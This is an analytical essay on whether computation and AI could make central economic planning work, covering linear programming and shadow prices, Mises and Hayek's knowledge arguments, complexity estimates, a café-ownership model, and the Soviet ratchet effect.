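Leontief's table gives each product one recipe, so once somebody has fixed final demand there is nothing left to choose. In practice, a factory can often make the same thing in several ways, or several things with the same machines. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out a method for finding the best use of limited resources, now called linear programming. The planner states an objective function, the quantity the plan should make as large as possible, and lists the limits on what factories can do. The objective and the limits must all be linear, so the ten-thousandth sheet takes exactly as much cloth and labour as the first.

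Suppose a sewing workshop has 120 metres of cloth and 90 hours of labour. A shirt needs 1 metre and 2 hours, and a sheet needs 3 metres and 1 hour. The planner values a shirt at 4 points and a sheet at 7. If the workshop makes only shirts, it runs out of labour after 45 and earns 180 points. If it makes only sheets, it runs out of cloth after 40 and earns 280. The best plan is 30 of each, which uses all the cloth and all the labour and earns 330.

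The calculation also gives each resource a shadow price, which is how much one more unit would add to the plan's total value. With another metre of cloth, the best plan becomes 29.8 shirts and 30.4 sheets, and the total rises from 330 points to 332, so the shadow price of cloth is 2. Another hour of labour would raise the total to 331, so the shadow price of labour is 1. The manager can use these prices to judge small changes without recalculating the whole plan. A way of cutting that saves a metre of cloth but takes three extra hours would lower the total by 1 point. A tablecloth that needs 2 metres and 1 hour uses resources worth 5 points, so it should be made only if the planner values it at more than 5.

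This partly answers the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, who argued in 1920 that without market prices for capital goods, such as machines and steel, a planner cannot compare the costs of alternative plans. Economists call this the calculation problem. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) notes that one of his examples was how a socialist state could find the cheapest way to build a railway. Shadow prices would let the state add up the cost of each route in a common unit.

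Cottrell and Cockshott prefer to count costs in hours of labour, which a planner can get from Leontief's table. If a unit of fuel takes 1 hour of direct work and a unit of steel takes 3, counting the labour in their inputs raises the totals to 3.5 and 4.5 hours. Mises had already objected that such sums leave out the cost of scarce natural resources. Cottrell and Cockshott think they can meet the objection, but shadow prices deal with it more directly, because anything that limits the plan gets a price, whether or not it took labour to produce.

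Shadow prices still depend on what the planner thinks things are worth. If a sheet were worth 14 points instead of 7, the best plan would be 40 sheets and no shirts, which would leave 50 hours of labour unused and reduce the shadow price of labour to zero. Kantorovich avoided choosing such values by fixing a "given assortment", for instance one shirt to every sheet, and maximising the number of sets. In his essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), Shalizi objects that this only moves the problem, since somebody still has to choose the proportions.

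### Lange's computer

Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins argued that no socialist planner could solve the thousands of simultaneous equations involved in setting prices. In the 1930s, the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could find prices much as a market does. They could start with arbitrary prices, raise the price of anything in short supply, lower the price of anything in surplus, and continue until supply matched demand.

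By the time he wrote *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange thought his reply could be much shorter: "so what's the trouble?" A computer would solve the equations "in less than a second", he wrote, and the market was itself a computing device "of the preelectronic age". Another attraction was that a computer could correct wrong prices before they hurt anyone. A market corrects them in the real economy, where each one brings a shortage, a glut or an undeserved loss, and the corrections may overshoot and never settle.

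The rest of the essay is more cautious. Lange accepted that some economies might be too complicated for any computer. He expected shops to go on selling consumer goods, and actual sales to show whether the computed forecasts were right. He thought computers would help most with long-term investment. He considered current prices a poor guide there because a big investment changes the conditions that produced them. He noted that people did not want television sets until there was a television industry. He wanted planners to compute future shadow prices for such investments.

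He did not try to count the operations a national plan would take. Later estimates by others put the computing time at anywhere from minutes to millions of years.

### From a million years to seventeen minutes

Cottrell and Cockshott asked how long it would take to solve Leontief's equation for the Soviet Union, which by one estimate had about 10 million distinct products. They assumed a mid-1980s supercomputer that carried out 200 million instructions a second. The textbook method, Gaussian elimination, needs a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of products and would have taken about 1.5 million years. Twenty rounds of correction, as in the fuel and steel example, would have taken about three years.

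Their last improvement was to leave out the zeros in the table. Almost every entry in a table of 10 million products is zero, because a product like bread uses few of the others as direct inputs. If each product has about a hundred direct inputs, a program can store only those. This cuts the number of multiplications in each round from 100 trillion to 1 billion, and the whole job takes 17 minutes.

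Shalizi reached a very different figure, about a thousand years, even though he assumed a much faster machine. His calculation was harder because he looked for the best of all the plans that balance, while Cottrell and Cockshott looked for just one. He also pointed out that a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so a plan has to treat the same product in two cities as two products. Twelve million goods in a thousand places make 12 billion variables, even before perishable goods are separated by date.

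The fastest general methods for solving a linear program are guaranteed to finish in a number of steps that grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of variables. A thousand times as many variables therefore takes about 30 billion times as long. Shalizi generously supposed that a computer could handle 12 million variables in one second. At that speed, 12 billion variables would take about a thousand years. Accepting a less exact answer hardly helps, because under this formula extra precision adds little computing time. In *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planning, the people around Kantorovich propose computing only the prices and letting factories trade at them. This doesn't help either because, so far as anyone knows, finding the best prices is as hard as finding the best plan.

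Splitting Leontief's equation by location would make Cottrell and Cockshott's calculation only about a thousand times longer, if each local product still had a hundred inputs. Their 17 minutes would become 12 days on the same old machine. Most of the gap between the two estimates therefore comes from seeking the best plan instead of a workable one.

Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years is now out of date too. Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, solved a linear program with 13.6 billion variables in 32 minutes on 76 graphics processors. They used a different method from those behind the n^3.5 formula. It repeatedly improves a rough solution by multiplying it by the table of coefficients, which is quick when most of the coefficients are zero. Shalizi had allowed that economic problems might have a special structure that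 made them easier to solve, but he looked for sectors that were independent of each other and found none, because every sector uses labour. For the newer method, it is enough that each variable appears in only a few equations.

A national plan would still be much harder to compute than this record. The researchers generated their largest problem artificially, and it had only 2 million constraints. A plan for 12 million goods in a thousand places needs at least one constraint for each good in each place, or 12 billion, and no problem that Deza and colleagues solved had more than 163 million. Problems of the same size can also differ greatly in difficulty. Two of their test problems, both about heat flow, match in number of variables and in number of constraints, yet they solved one in eight hours and never solved the other. No one has therefore demonstrated a complete linear plan for a large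 country, but there is no longer a good reason to expect computing one to take centuries.

Shalizi also considered replacing the single calculation with many computers, each planning part of the economy mostly independently of the others. Each computer would then behave much like a firm, and the mismatches between them would look much like the disorder that socialists dislike in markets. He observes that if the computers bargained in pairs, the planners would be running a market. The computers could then approach a set of balancing prices faster than any central method known when he wrote, though the outcome would depend on which of them happened to trade first.

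### Projects that cannot be divided

Linear programming allows plans with fractional quantities, such as 29.8 shirts. This is harmless if the workshop makes thousands of shirts, but it is a problem for dams, because half a dam holds back no water. Similarly, a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway however few passengers it carries. In such cases, a mixture of two workable plans may not be workable.

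Suppose a region has a budget of 10 and three projects to choose from. A dam costs 6 and brings a benefit of 9, and each of two hospitals costs 5 and brings a benefit of 7. The dam gives the most benefit per unit of cost, so a linear plan builds the dam and four-fifths of a hospital, for a total benefit of 14.6. If the planner then drops the incomplete hospital, the benefit falls to 9. The best plan using only whole projects is to build both hospitals, for a benefit of 14.

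Shadow prices fail here too, because no price leads separate project managers to the best combination. The dam's manager would reject it only if the planner charged at least 1.5 points for each unit of the budget, but the hospitals' manager would accept them only if the charge were at most 1.4. Markets have this problem as much as planners do, and Shalizi notes that it also undermines the standard proofs that markets are efficient.

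With three projects, the planner can check all eight combinations. Each further project doubles the number, and with 300 there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. There are usually short cuts, so the number of combinations doesn't prove that the problem is hard. A stronger argument comes from complexity theory, which calls a problem easy, or in the class P, if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer that quickly. In general, choosing among indivisible projects is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no method is fast in every case, but nobody has proved it.

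Until recently, people often went further and assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. According to the hypothesis, the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with n. OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs in October 2026 that this is false, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. P versus NP is still open, because the new methods are faster than exponential but much slower than any fixed power of n. The hypothesis can therefore no longer support the claim that a planner would need exponential time to choose among projects.

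In practice the planner gains nothing from the discovery. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, gives the new running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). When n rises from a thousand to a million, the divisor in that exponent rises only from about 2.6 to 3.7. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's version of the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

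Not all hard problems become easier, even in theory. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several that nobody knows how to speed up this way, most of them because the chosen points must form a connected network, as they must when designing a railway or a power grid. The new algorithms also do not disprove the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older and weaker assumption. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains that this hypothesis rules out only much larger time savings than the new algorithms achieve.

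All these results concern finding exact best answers in the worst case. A caretaker AI choosing which hospitals and dams to build wouldn't have to solve the worst case or find the exact best plan. The public would lose little if the AI's plan were within 1 per cent of the best, and the governments and firms that choose projects now can't find the exact best plan either.

### A planner against a market

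*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) uses simulations to test whether a computed plan gives better results than a market. Each simulated economy has 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner observes demand with an average error of about 3 per cent, solves Leontief's equation, keeps within each sector's capacity and gives priority to essential goods. In the market, firms respond to expected profits, and prices adjust to excess demand over ten rounds. A second version of the market has smoother prices and more protection against shocks.

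A separate part of the program scores the outcomes on eleven kinds of loss, such as unmet demand, inequality, poor quality and violations of rights, and averages the scores over 25 random sets of weights. On five economies he held back for testing, the planner had a mean loss of 0.110, against 0.270 for the better market and 0.313 for the ordinary one. The planner also won under every set of weights. An automated search found no conditions that would make the planner lose, but the search took only 18 steps for each type of economy.

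Fernández Salguero then explains why this shouldn't be taken as a victory for planning. The planner uses the input–output table, but the firms never buy inputs from each other, so the two systems don't face the same production problem. The program assigns firms to sectors at random, which leaves about 41 per cent of sectors without any firm, and no firm can move into an empty one. The program also sets the planner's rights violations to zero whatever the planner does. The planner has a built-in rule to meet at least 94 per cent of essential demand where capacity allows. The market has no comparable rule, although unmet essential demand is one of the things the judge measures. Four of the five types of test economy had already appeared in training.

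One of his criticisms is more damaging than he makes it sound. The judge compares the planner's total output with final demand, without subtracting what industry uses up. It would therefore find no fuel shortage in the country with the wrong steel coefficient, which produced 85 units against a final demand of 50, even though final users received only 44. A benchmark that can't detect this error is a weak test of how well a planner copes with bad data.

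The simulation does support Fernández Salguero's narrower conclusion that "Computation is not the binding constraint". The program solved the equations for 2,600 sectors in under a hundredth of a second.

### When computing power was the obstacle

Cottrell and Cockshott, who want planning to work, concede that people who called detailed calculation impracticable in the first half of the twentieth century were probably right. In 1920 the Soviet economist Stanislav Strumilin proposed planning in units of labour, but the Central Statistical Administration could not manage the calculations. For decades afterwards Soviet officials balanced supplies and uses by hand, a practice that *Optimizing things in the USSR* calls "kind of a trainwreck". The first Soviet input–output table, in 1960, covered 157 products.

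They estimate that this obstacle ended in the 1980s, at least for a plan that merely balances. But a modern computer would not have solved the problem for the planners of 1960, because their table had only 157 rows. Kantorovich thought such tables were far too crude for planning because they group together products that cannot replace each other. For example, a girder and a steel pipe may share a row, but a builder who needs one cannot use the other.

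A table for 10 million products with a hundred inputs each has a billion entries. Cottrell and Cockshott acknowledge that their figure of 17 minutes excludes collecting these entries, though they think a network of cheap computers in every enterprise could do it. Somebody has to measure each entry, report it honestly, and revise it when a factory changes its methods. If 99.9 per cent of the entries were right, a million would still be wrong. Many of those errors would do little harm, but planners would discover some of the others only after shortages had left people without goods.

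## Knowledge that never reaches the planner

A caretaker AI can plan only with the information that reaches it. Since 1920, critics of central planning have made four separate claims about why some of the information a planner needs never arrives. The claims concern prices for capital goods, scattered facts, unspoken skills, and discoveries that people make only by competing. People often treat them as a single "knowledge problem" and argue about whether a big enough computer would solve it, but faster computers or fuller records would dispose of some of the claims and barely affect others.

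### Prices for capital goods

Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, accepted that a socialist state could keep a market in consumer goods. If people swap one cigar for five cigarettes, officials learn how much they value each. The calculation problem arises only with capital goods:

1. To choose between two ways of producing something, a planner has to add up the different resources that each uses, which requires a common unit.
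2. Tonnes, metres and hours of labour do not provide one.
3. Money prices do, but capital goods have prices only where separate owners buy and sell them.
4. In a socialist state the community owns all the capital goods, so nobody buys or sells them.

He concluded that the planner cannot tell an economical method from a wasteful one. He used an example to show why counting labour hours does not solve this problem. Two products each take ten hours of labour in total. One needs eight hours of direct work and two units of a raw material that takes an hour a unit to extract, and the other needs nine hours and one unit. The first uses twice as much of a material that may be running out, but the labour hours don't reflect this.

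Only the third premise fails. Kantorovich's shadow prices give a planner with good data a common unit without any buying or selling. Mises came close to this idea. He allowed that officials might value a resource by working out which needs would go unmet without it, but thought they could not express the answer in a common unit.

Some of his followers defend a stronger claim. The economist Joseph Salerno, in a postscript to *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, writes that a planner who knew every resource, every technique and everybody's ranking of consumer goods still could not find the best allocation, or even recognise a ludicrously bad one. He relies on Mises's remark that one human mind is too weak to survey so many goods, but that limit does not apply to computers. A smaller difficulty remains. From two people's rankings, a planner can learn that one prefers bread to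 wine and the other wine to bread, but not whose preference should count for more when both goods are scarce. In a market, this depends on what each person can pay. A planner has to decide how much weight to give each person's preferences, however much computing power is available.

Economists and mathematicians are also trying to prove that planning is logically impossible. Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026), in *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, turned Mises's theory of human action into formal axioms and used the proof-checking program Lean to confirm that the axioms don't contradict each other. They say that adding production to the system will let them construct an economy that simulates any given computer program. It would then be undecidable whether some feasible allocation reaches a given target, meaning that no single program could answer this question correctly for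 every economy. They leave the proof to future work.

Even if it were proved, the result would have little bearing on a caretaker AI. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but programmers know that plenty of particular programs do. Similarly, a planner has to deal with one country, with finite stocks and a plan that ends on a certain date, not every economy a logician can construct. The theorem would favour markets only if buyers and sellers could together solve a problem that no program can. Komendarczyk and colleagues also say they do not mean to rule out an omniscient planner.

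### Facts of time and place

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, agreed that finding the best plan would be "purely one of logic" for a mind with all the relevant facts, but he denied that any mind could have them. A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, a foreman knows which machine is idle, and a merchant knows who has surplus stock. Few people know any one of these facts, and each is useful only for a short time. They reach a central office as statistics, but statisticians produce totals by ignoring differences of place and quality between items. Hayek concluded that the planner must leave decisions that depend on such facts to the "man on the spot".

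The man on the spot, by contrast, knows little about the rest of the economy. Hayek's answer was the price system. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price goes up and thousands of firms use less of it without needing to know which of the two happened.

This argument applies to statistics, but not to all records. In 1945 a ministry could do little with a million separate facts except add them up, whereas a computer can keep them separate. In *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use Hayek's own examples to point out that Walmart's systems, which draw on detailed sales data, can now hold more information than a local shopkeeper has about half-filled lorries, spare stock and a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream. The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for people who build AI, gives the example in *AI won’t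 fix central planning* of a farmer who knows that the south-east corner of one field drains badly. Anyone with a moisture sensor there would know that too.

Much of this claim would therefore fail if the planner had more data, provided that people report honestly and the reports arrive while the facts still matter. Prices would still have some use, because a manager can react to one number faster than to a description of the whole economy. But a planner can use such numbers too. Hayek himself thought that a single mind in charge of everything would have to attach an index of scarcity to each resource to avoid solving the whole allocation problem again after every small change.

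### Skill that people cannot put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", a line that the Cosmos Institute quotes. Cyclists, for example, stay upright by making small steering corrections that they usually could not describe. Economists have used this tacit knowledge to argue against planning. They are right that reports leave out what skilled people know but cannot state. But concluding that the planner can never have this knowledge also requires assuming that a planner learns only from statements.

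Machine learning has made that assumption false. Polanyi said that no schooling in the theory of the motor car could replace a driver's skill. He may have been right about schooling, but engineers trained self-driving cars on data from actual driving. Language is an even better example, because few people can state the rules of their own grammar, and Hayek mentioned language alongside markets as something through which people use knowledge that none of them has individually. *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Davidson, 2024) quotes a 2019 book which observes that talking in ordinary language and describing a scene, both easy for young children, had proved harder for AI than diagnosing complex diseases. AI systems now do both, and they learned from examples without anyone writing out the rules. A machine could be trained to grade cotton in the same way, by having Asimov's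 buyers handle thousands of bales while instruments recorded the feel of each tuft and the sound of its crackle.

In September 2025 Brynjolfsson and Hitzig listed some things that people still did better than machines, including folding laundry, buttoning a shirt, throwing a curve ball and reading a stranger's face. They expected the list to shrink, so a list like this is not enough to show that a planner could never have some kind of knowledge.

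The Cosmos Institute tries to supply one. In its example, a bank manager meets a local business owner about extending his loan and senses that something is wrong. She takes in his posture, the rhythm of his speech and the contrast with earlier meetings all at once, and could not list the signs afterwards. The Institute grants that a car can learn to drive, but considers her judgement different in kind because she is interpreting a person, not just reacting to a physical scene. It says that more processing power has no bearing on that gap. It supports this by observing that AI falters at complicated social games, but that observation describes AI only at one point in time.

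Its stronger point is that training data contains only what somebody decided to record. A bank might keep the transcript and the repayment history but not the handshake or the pauses. Cameras and microphones would capture much of what is missing, but they wouldn't show how many of the people the bank turned away would have repaid, because it sees repayment only from people it lends to. Both the manager and a system trained on the bank's records could therefore inherit a mistaken suspicion and never get the evidence against it.

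Finally, the Institute argues that only someone who personally feels conflicting risks and obligations can notice when the usual categories no longer fit. That may be how the manager notices, but it doesn't follow that there is no other way. A driverless car, for example, can avoid a collision without feeling fear.

A machine can learn a skill from examples only if the skill leaves some trace that a machine can record, somebody can tell good results from bad ones, and there are enough cases. Driving meets all three conditions, but a radiologist's knowledge of a very rare disease may not meet the third. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people to keep an advantage longest in rare cases like this.

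### Facts that nobody knows until somebody tries

Up to this point the missing knowledge has existed somewhere, in a shipper's notebook or a bank manager's head. Hayek, in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), the translation of a lecture he gave in 1968, was concerned with facts that nobody has yet:

1. Nobody knows in advance which goods people will want, or who can make them most cheaply.
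2. Rival firms find out by trying. Prices give them an idea of where to look, and losses stop the attempts that fail.
3. A planner can collect only what somebody already knows.

A planner who abolishes competition loses the facts that competition would have uncovered. Hayek compares markets with examinations, sporting events and prizes for poems, which would be pointless if the organisers knew the winner beforehand.

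He was frank about the weaknesses of this theory. Nobody can measure how well competition discovers facts in the cases that matter, because they would already need to know those facts. We can only compare societies that rely on competition with others that don't. Competition is also expensive, and it works partly by disappointing people. He conceded that an economy could produce more if all the knowledge that anyone "possessed or could acquire" were in one place, ready to enter into a computer, but he thought no known method could achieve this. His argument against planning is therefore a comparison of the available methods, and a new one could change the result.

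*Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem* (Kirzner, 1984) explains why searching harder can only partly close the gap, because even an efficient search finds only what the searcher knows to be missing. A man looking for a woman's telephone number may not realize that she is in the same room, that the number is already on the list beside his telephone, or that she is the wrong person to ask. Kirzner argues that in a market, other people's ignorance creates a chance to profit. If the same coat costs 40 dollars in one town and 70 in the next, somebody will eventually notice, even though no one ordered a search. He admits that economists know very little about how people come to notice such opportunities.

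Kirzner (2005), in *Information-Knowledge and Action-Knowledge*, distinguishes having a fact from being moved to act on it. The Cosmos Institute retells his story of a mother who pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child, then sees that it is only marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have made from things in her kitchen for less than a dollar. The Institute concludes that alertness is hard to program, but the story may show the reverse, because the mother overlooked a combination of things she already had, and a machine can run through far more combinations than she could. Greater intelligence should reduce this kind of ignorance a good deal, though Kirzner is right that nobody can be sure none is left.

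Sony's Walkman is a harder case. Co-founder Akio Morita launched it in 1979 over his colleagues' objections, after Sony's surveys had repeatedly found no demand for a tape player that could not record. The Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data about what consumers said they wanted would have led to the Walkman, because the desire for it came partly from the product itself. Yet by the Institute's own account, Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach and listening to music in their cars. Their behavior showed that they already wanted music on the move. The surveys missed this because Sony was asking about a product nobody had used. This is a good reason for a planner to distrust surveys, but it does not show that preferences don't exist until people choose.

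Some preferences clearly change after people get a new product. Once people owned a Walkman, they came to expect music on trains and walks, and a forecast made in 1978 would have had to predict that change too. But this doesn't by itself favour markets, since Lange used the same observation about television sets to argue for planned investment.

A caretaker AI might have thought of the Walkman sooner than Morita did, and with fewer failures, but it would still have had to make some Walkmans and see whether people bought them. It could run such trials without private firms, but it could not easily reproduce the independence of separate companies. If Morita had given in to his colleagues, another company could still have tried the idea, whereas a single planner who wrongly rejects a product stops it everywhere. The caretaker could reserve some resources for people to try ideas it considers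 bad, which would mean deliberately leaving part of the economy out of its plan.

### A model of central and local control

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model how AI might change the balance between local and central control within firms. In one example, they consider whether the headquarters of a café chain or its local managers should own the premises and the ovens.

A contract can't specify everything a manager should do, so she decides how much effort to put into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards she and headquarters divide the proceeds. Each party's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could have joined the business, a rule called the Shapley value. If the manager owns the café, she could earn something from it without headquarters, which she couldn't do if headquarters owned it. Ownership therefore increases her share, and with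 it her reason to make the effort.

In the first case, nobody can transfer what she has learned. Her ovens are then worthless to headquarters without her, so headquarters gains no incentive by owning them, while she loses some of hers. Local ownership therefore produces more in total, which is Hayek's conclusion, derived here from incentives.

AI changes the model in two ways. It turns the manager's knowledge into data that headquarters can own, and it lets headquarters process the data of more cafés. Let N be the number of cafés and K the number that headquarters can process. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs the cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of the value of her effort that she could obtain alone. If all the cafés are alike, central ownership produces more whenever

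λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, the expression in brackets is 1 + 0.2 × 101/99, or about 1.204. If headquarters can process 50 cafés, N/K is 2 and λ has to exceed about 2.41, compared with about 1.20 if it can process all 100. If coordination makes effort one and a half times as valuable, so λ is 1.5, the condition holds once headquarters can process 81 cafés.

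The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also be better at lower values of λ. Part of the steep fall comes from an assumption that disadvantages headquarters. When headquarters owns a café that it can't process, the manager's effort there adds nothing to what the manager and headquarters could produce without the other cafés. If such a café could keep operating without coordination, the same calculation would put the threshold for K = 50 at about 1.41 instead of 2.41, and extra processing power would make much less difference.

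Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence mainly from shops. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program to decide when each shop should mix dough, bake, call in extra staff or hand out free samples. The company's co-founder said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers, not the store managers, chose what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of the market in the 1970s and have over 40 per cent today. Firms that invest more in information technology tend to grow larger, mostly in sales rather than staff.

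The two company histories are good evidence that data can move decisions to the centre. The market shares are weaker evidence, because they measure how big firms are and not who makes decisions inside them. Both companies also bought flour, lorries and labour at market prices. Mises noted in 1920 that state-owned enterprises could calculate their costs only because they had a market economy around them, and Davidson raises the same point against drawing lessons from AI planning inside firms. Shadow prices weaken this objection in theory, but Walmart's success doesn't show that they would work in practice.

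The model cannot be extended to governing a society. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's parties agree at the start on who will own what, and they measure success by a surplus they can divide. People under a caretaker AI might never have agreed to it, might have nowhere else to go, and would disagree about what counts as success. Nobody could determine λ for a whole country. The formula describes who should own ovens if the aim is to make the most of everybody's effort, but a caretaker's claim to authority has to be justified in another way.

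### Replies to the case for centralisation

In the café model, headquarters can acquire local knowledge and keep it. But tastes change, and a manager who no longer owns the café has less reason to keep studying them. *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in July 2026, makes a general argument from this difficulty. It argues that AI can race ahead of people in chess and mathematics because the goal is fixed and no relevant facts are hidden. A chef inventing a recipe, however, has several goals, and her know-how changes with every attempt, so a central AI that copies it captures only what she knew at the time. The company therefore wants organisations to train their own models on their own work and keep adapting them. It cites Toyota, which in 2014 brought expert craftsmen back to its production line so that people would keep developing the skills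 they needed to teach the machines.

Thinking Machines sells customisable models and says openly that it benefits when customers make use of what sets them apart. But its distinction between chess and kitchens is useful, because it explains how AI can prove very hard theorems and still be unable to explain why a particular restaurant is empty on Tuesdays. The argument shows only that the learning has to happen in the kitchen. A caretaker AI could put a copy of itself in every restaurant, let each copy learn there, and keep the authority to itself. The "man on the spot" would then be a machine that answers to the centre. An objection to this arrangement has to rest on something other than where knowledge is located. Thinking Machines also argues that people's values are as scattered as their knowledge, and that whoever trains a single model for everyone encodes their own values in it.

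In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Zou (2025) responds directly to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. He accepts that AI strengthens the case for some planning, for instance in logistics, but maintains that data are not knowledge, prediction is not discovery, and simulated prices are not market prices. The first contrast is too quickly drawn, since a system that learns to drive from data has acquired what most people would call knowledge. The second is right where a fact depends on a trial that nobody has run. The third matters because a trader who misjudges the price of copper loses money and has to stop, while a planner who simulates the wrong price loses nothing until a shortage exposes the error. A well-designed caretaker could use unsold goods and empty shelves to correct itself, but it would have to let people's purchases override its forecasts. Zou concludes that AI planning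 works best inside a competitive economy, where firms and governments can check it against real prices.

In a 2023 Project Syndicate article, the economist Daron Acemoglu rejected the idea that AI would make central planning work. He says Stalin had enough information and used it to extract grain, so miscalculation did not cause the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, in which five million people died. This is a strong argument against giving anyone such power, but it doesn't settle what a planner with good intentions could know. Acemoglu also quotes Hayek's remark that some knowledge cannot enter into statistics, and infers that not even an all-powerful language model could handle it. That does not follow, because a language model can read a foreman's note directly instead of relying on a total compiled from thousands of notes.

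Acemoglu's other, more original concern is that a large share of humanity could end up getting its information from the same model, because only a few companies develop the leading AI systems. Hayek's argument for decentralisation assumes that people in different places know different things and form their own views. If the shipper, the foreman and the merchant all ask one system what to do, they will try fewer different things and notice fewer of its mistakes. Acemoglu concludes that governments may have to regulate to keep the use of information decentralised, although Hayek's admirers have usually cited him against regulation.

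### From goods to care, law and family life

The critics of planning mostly wrote about factories and shops. A caretaker AI might also make decisions about nursing homes, courts and raising children, and the four claims don't all apply equally well there.

Mises limited the calculation problem to goods that people exchange, so it hardly applies to health, happiness or honour. A household can also manage without calculation, because one person can see everything that goes on in it. Mises wrote that an engineer planning a waterworks can't enter the beauty of a waterfall in the accounts, except by counting the tourists who would stay away. He thought things like beauty and health were easier to take into account than machinery because people value them directly, but this is true only of a person choosing for himself. A caretaker deciding whether a dying man should spend his last weeks in hospital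 or at home has no direct sense of what either is worth to him and no price to consult, so it would have to ask him, and he may not know.

Hayek said that the problem of scattered knowledge was not peculiar to economics, and it also arises in care. One care worker knows that a resident stops eating when his daughter misses a visit. The night nurse knows that he has begun to fall, and the pharmacist knows that he has a new prescription. Hayek argued that prices bring scattered facts together in a market, but no price rises when the resident is in danger. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) describes the same problem in software companies. A developer may know that a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it, while a manager knows how vulnerable those users are. Neither sees the whole problem, and nothing like a market brings the two facts together.

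A caretaker AI therefore has more to contribute in a nursing home than in a well-supplied market. It could read the notes of the care worker, the nurse and the pharmacist together and connect the falls with the new drug. Gogoll's analysis also suggests why collecting the notes might not be enough. His developer sees the 72 hours as a technical detail, so he never raises it as a privacy question. If he does raise it, colleagues may discount his opinion because ethics is not his job. A caretaker AI would have to recognise what a fact means for the people it affects, and give proper weight to a cleaner's remark that contradicts a doctor's chart.

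Tacit knowledge is easier to learn in law than in family life. Courts publish judgments with reasons, and higher courts correct some of the mistakes, so a machine has plenty of examples to learn from. The impression a witness makes is harder to recover from a transcript, though a recording would preserve some of it. A father who can tell his daughter's tired cry from her hungry one leaves no record. To learn what he knows, a machine would have to watch the family constantly, and people behave differently when they are watched. It would also need a way to score the results, but the quality of an upbringing may not show for twenty years, and parents disagree about what a good one is.

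The argument from discovery can't rely on prices and profits outside the market, but its first premise may be truer there than in the market. In many courts, two lawyers compete to find facts and arguments that the judge would have missed, and a caretaker could preserve that contest even if it made the final ruling itself. Families have no such procedure. People find out whether they want children, or can live with a particular partner, largely by doing it, and others learn from watching them. If a caretaker steered each couple towards the life it predicted would suit them, fewer people would try anything else, so the caretaker would have less and less evidence on whether its predictions were right.

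## Distorted reports and resistant officials in Soviet planning

Soviet factory managers, unlike Hayek's shipper and foreman, had a particular reason to hide what they knew. They knew roughly how much their factories could make, how much steel they really needed and how much they had already stored away. Reporting any of this honestly could bring a harder target or a smaller delivery. The ministries that received their reports also had their own interests, which determined what happened to the most ambitious Soviet attempt to plan by computer.

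### The ratchet effect

Suppose a plant can make 120 units in a good year and 100 in a bad one. Its manager earns a bonus for meeting the target, and the ministry sets each year's target at last year's output. If she delivers 120 in a good year, her next target is 120, and if a bad year follows, she can make only 100 and loses the bonus. If she delivers 100 every year, the target stays at 100 and she always gets the bonus. Delivering the other 20 units would earn her nothing and might cost her a bonus later, so she never delivers more than 100. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which people hide what they can do because good results lead to harder targets. If half the years are good, the country loses an average of 10 units a year, and the ministry doesn't notice because the plant always meets its target.

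The manager has more reason to produce if she earns a bonus for every unit above the target and loses the same amount for every unit below it. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed how the ratchet weakens that reason, using a model in which a firm plans over many years and its results feed into its later targets. Let b be the bonus per unit and r the rate at which the manager discounts next year's income. Let λ be the fraction of any excess over the target that the ministry adds to the next target. An extra unit today earns her b. It also raises next year's target by λ, the one after that by λ(1 − λ), and so on, and each increase costs her b per unit. After subtracting these discounted losses, the extra unit is worth

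b × r/(r + λ)

With a bonus of 6 roubles, a discount rate of 10 per cent and a λ of one half, the extra unit is worth 1 rouble. If the ministry adds the whole excess to the next target, λ is 1 and the extra unit is worth about 55 kopecks.

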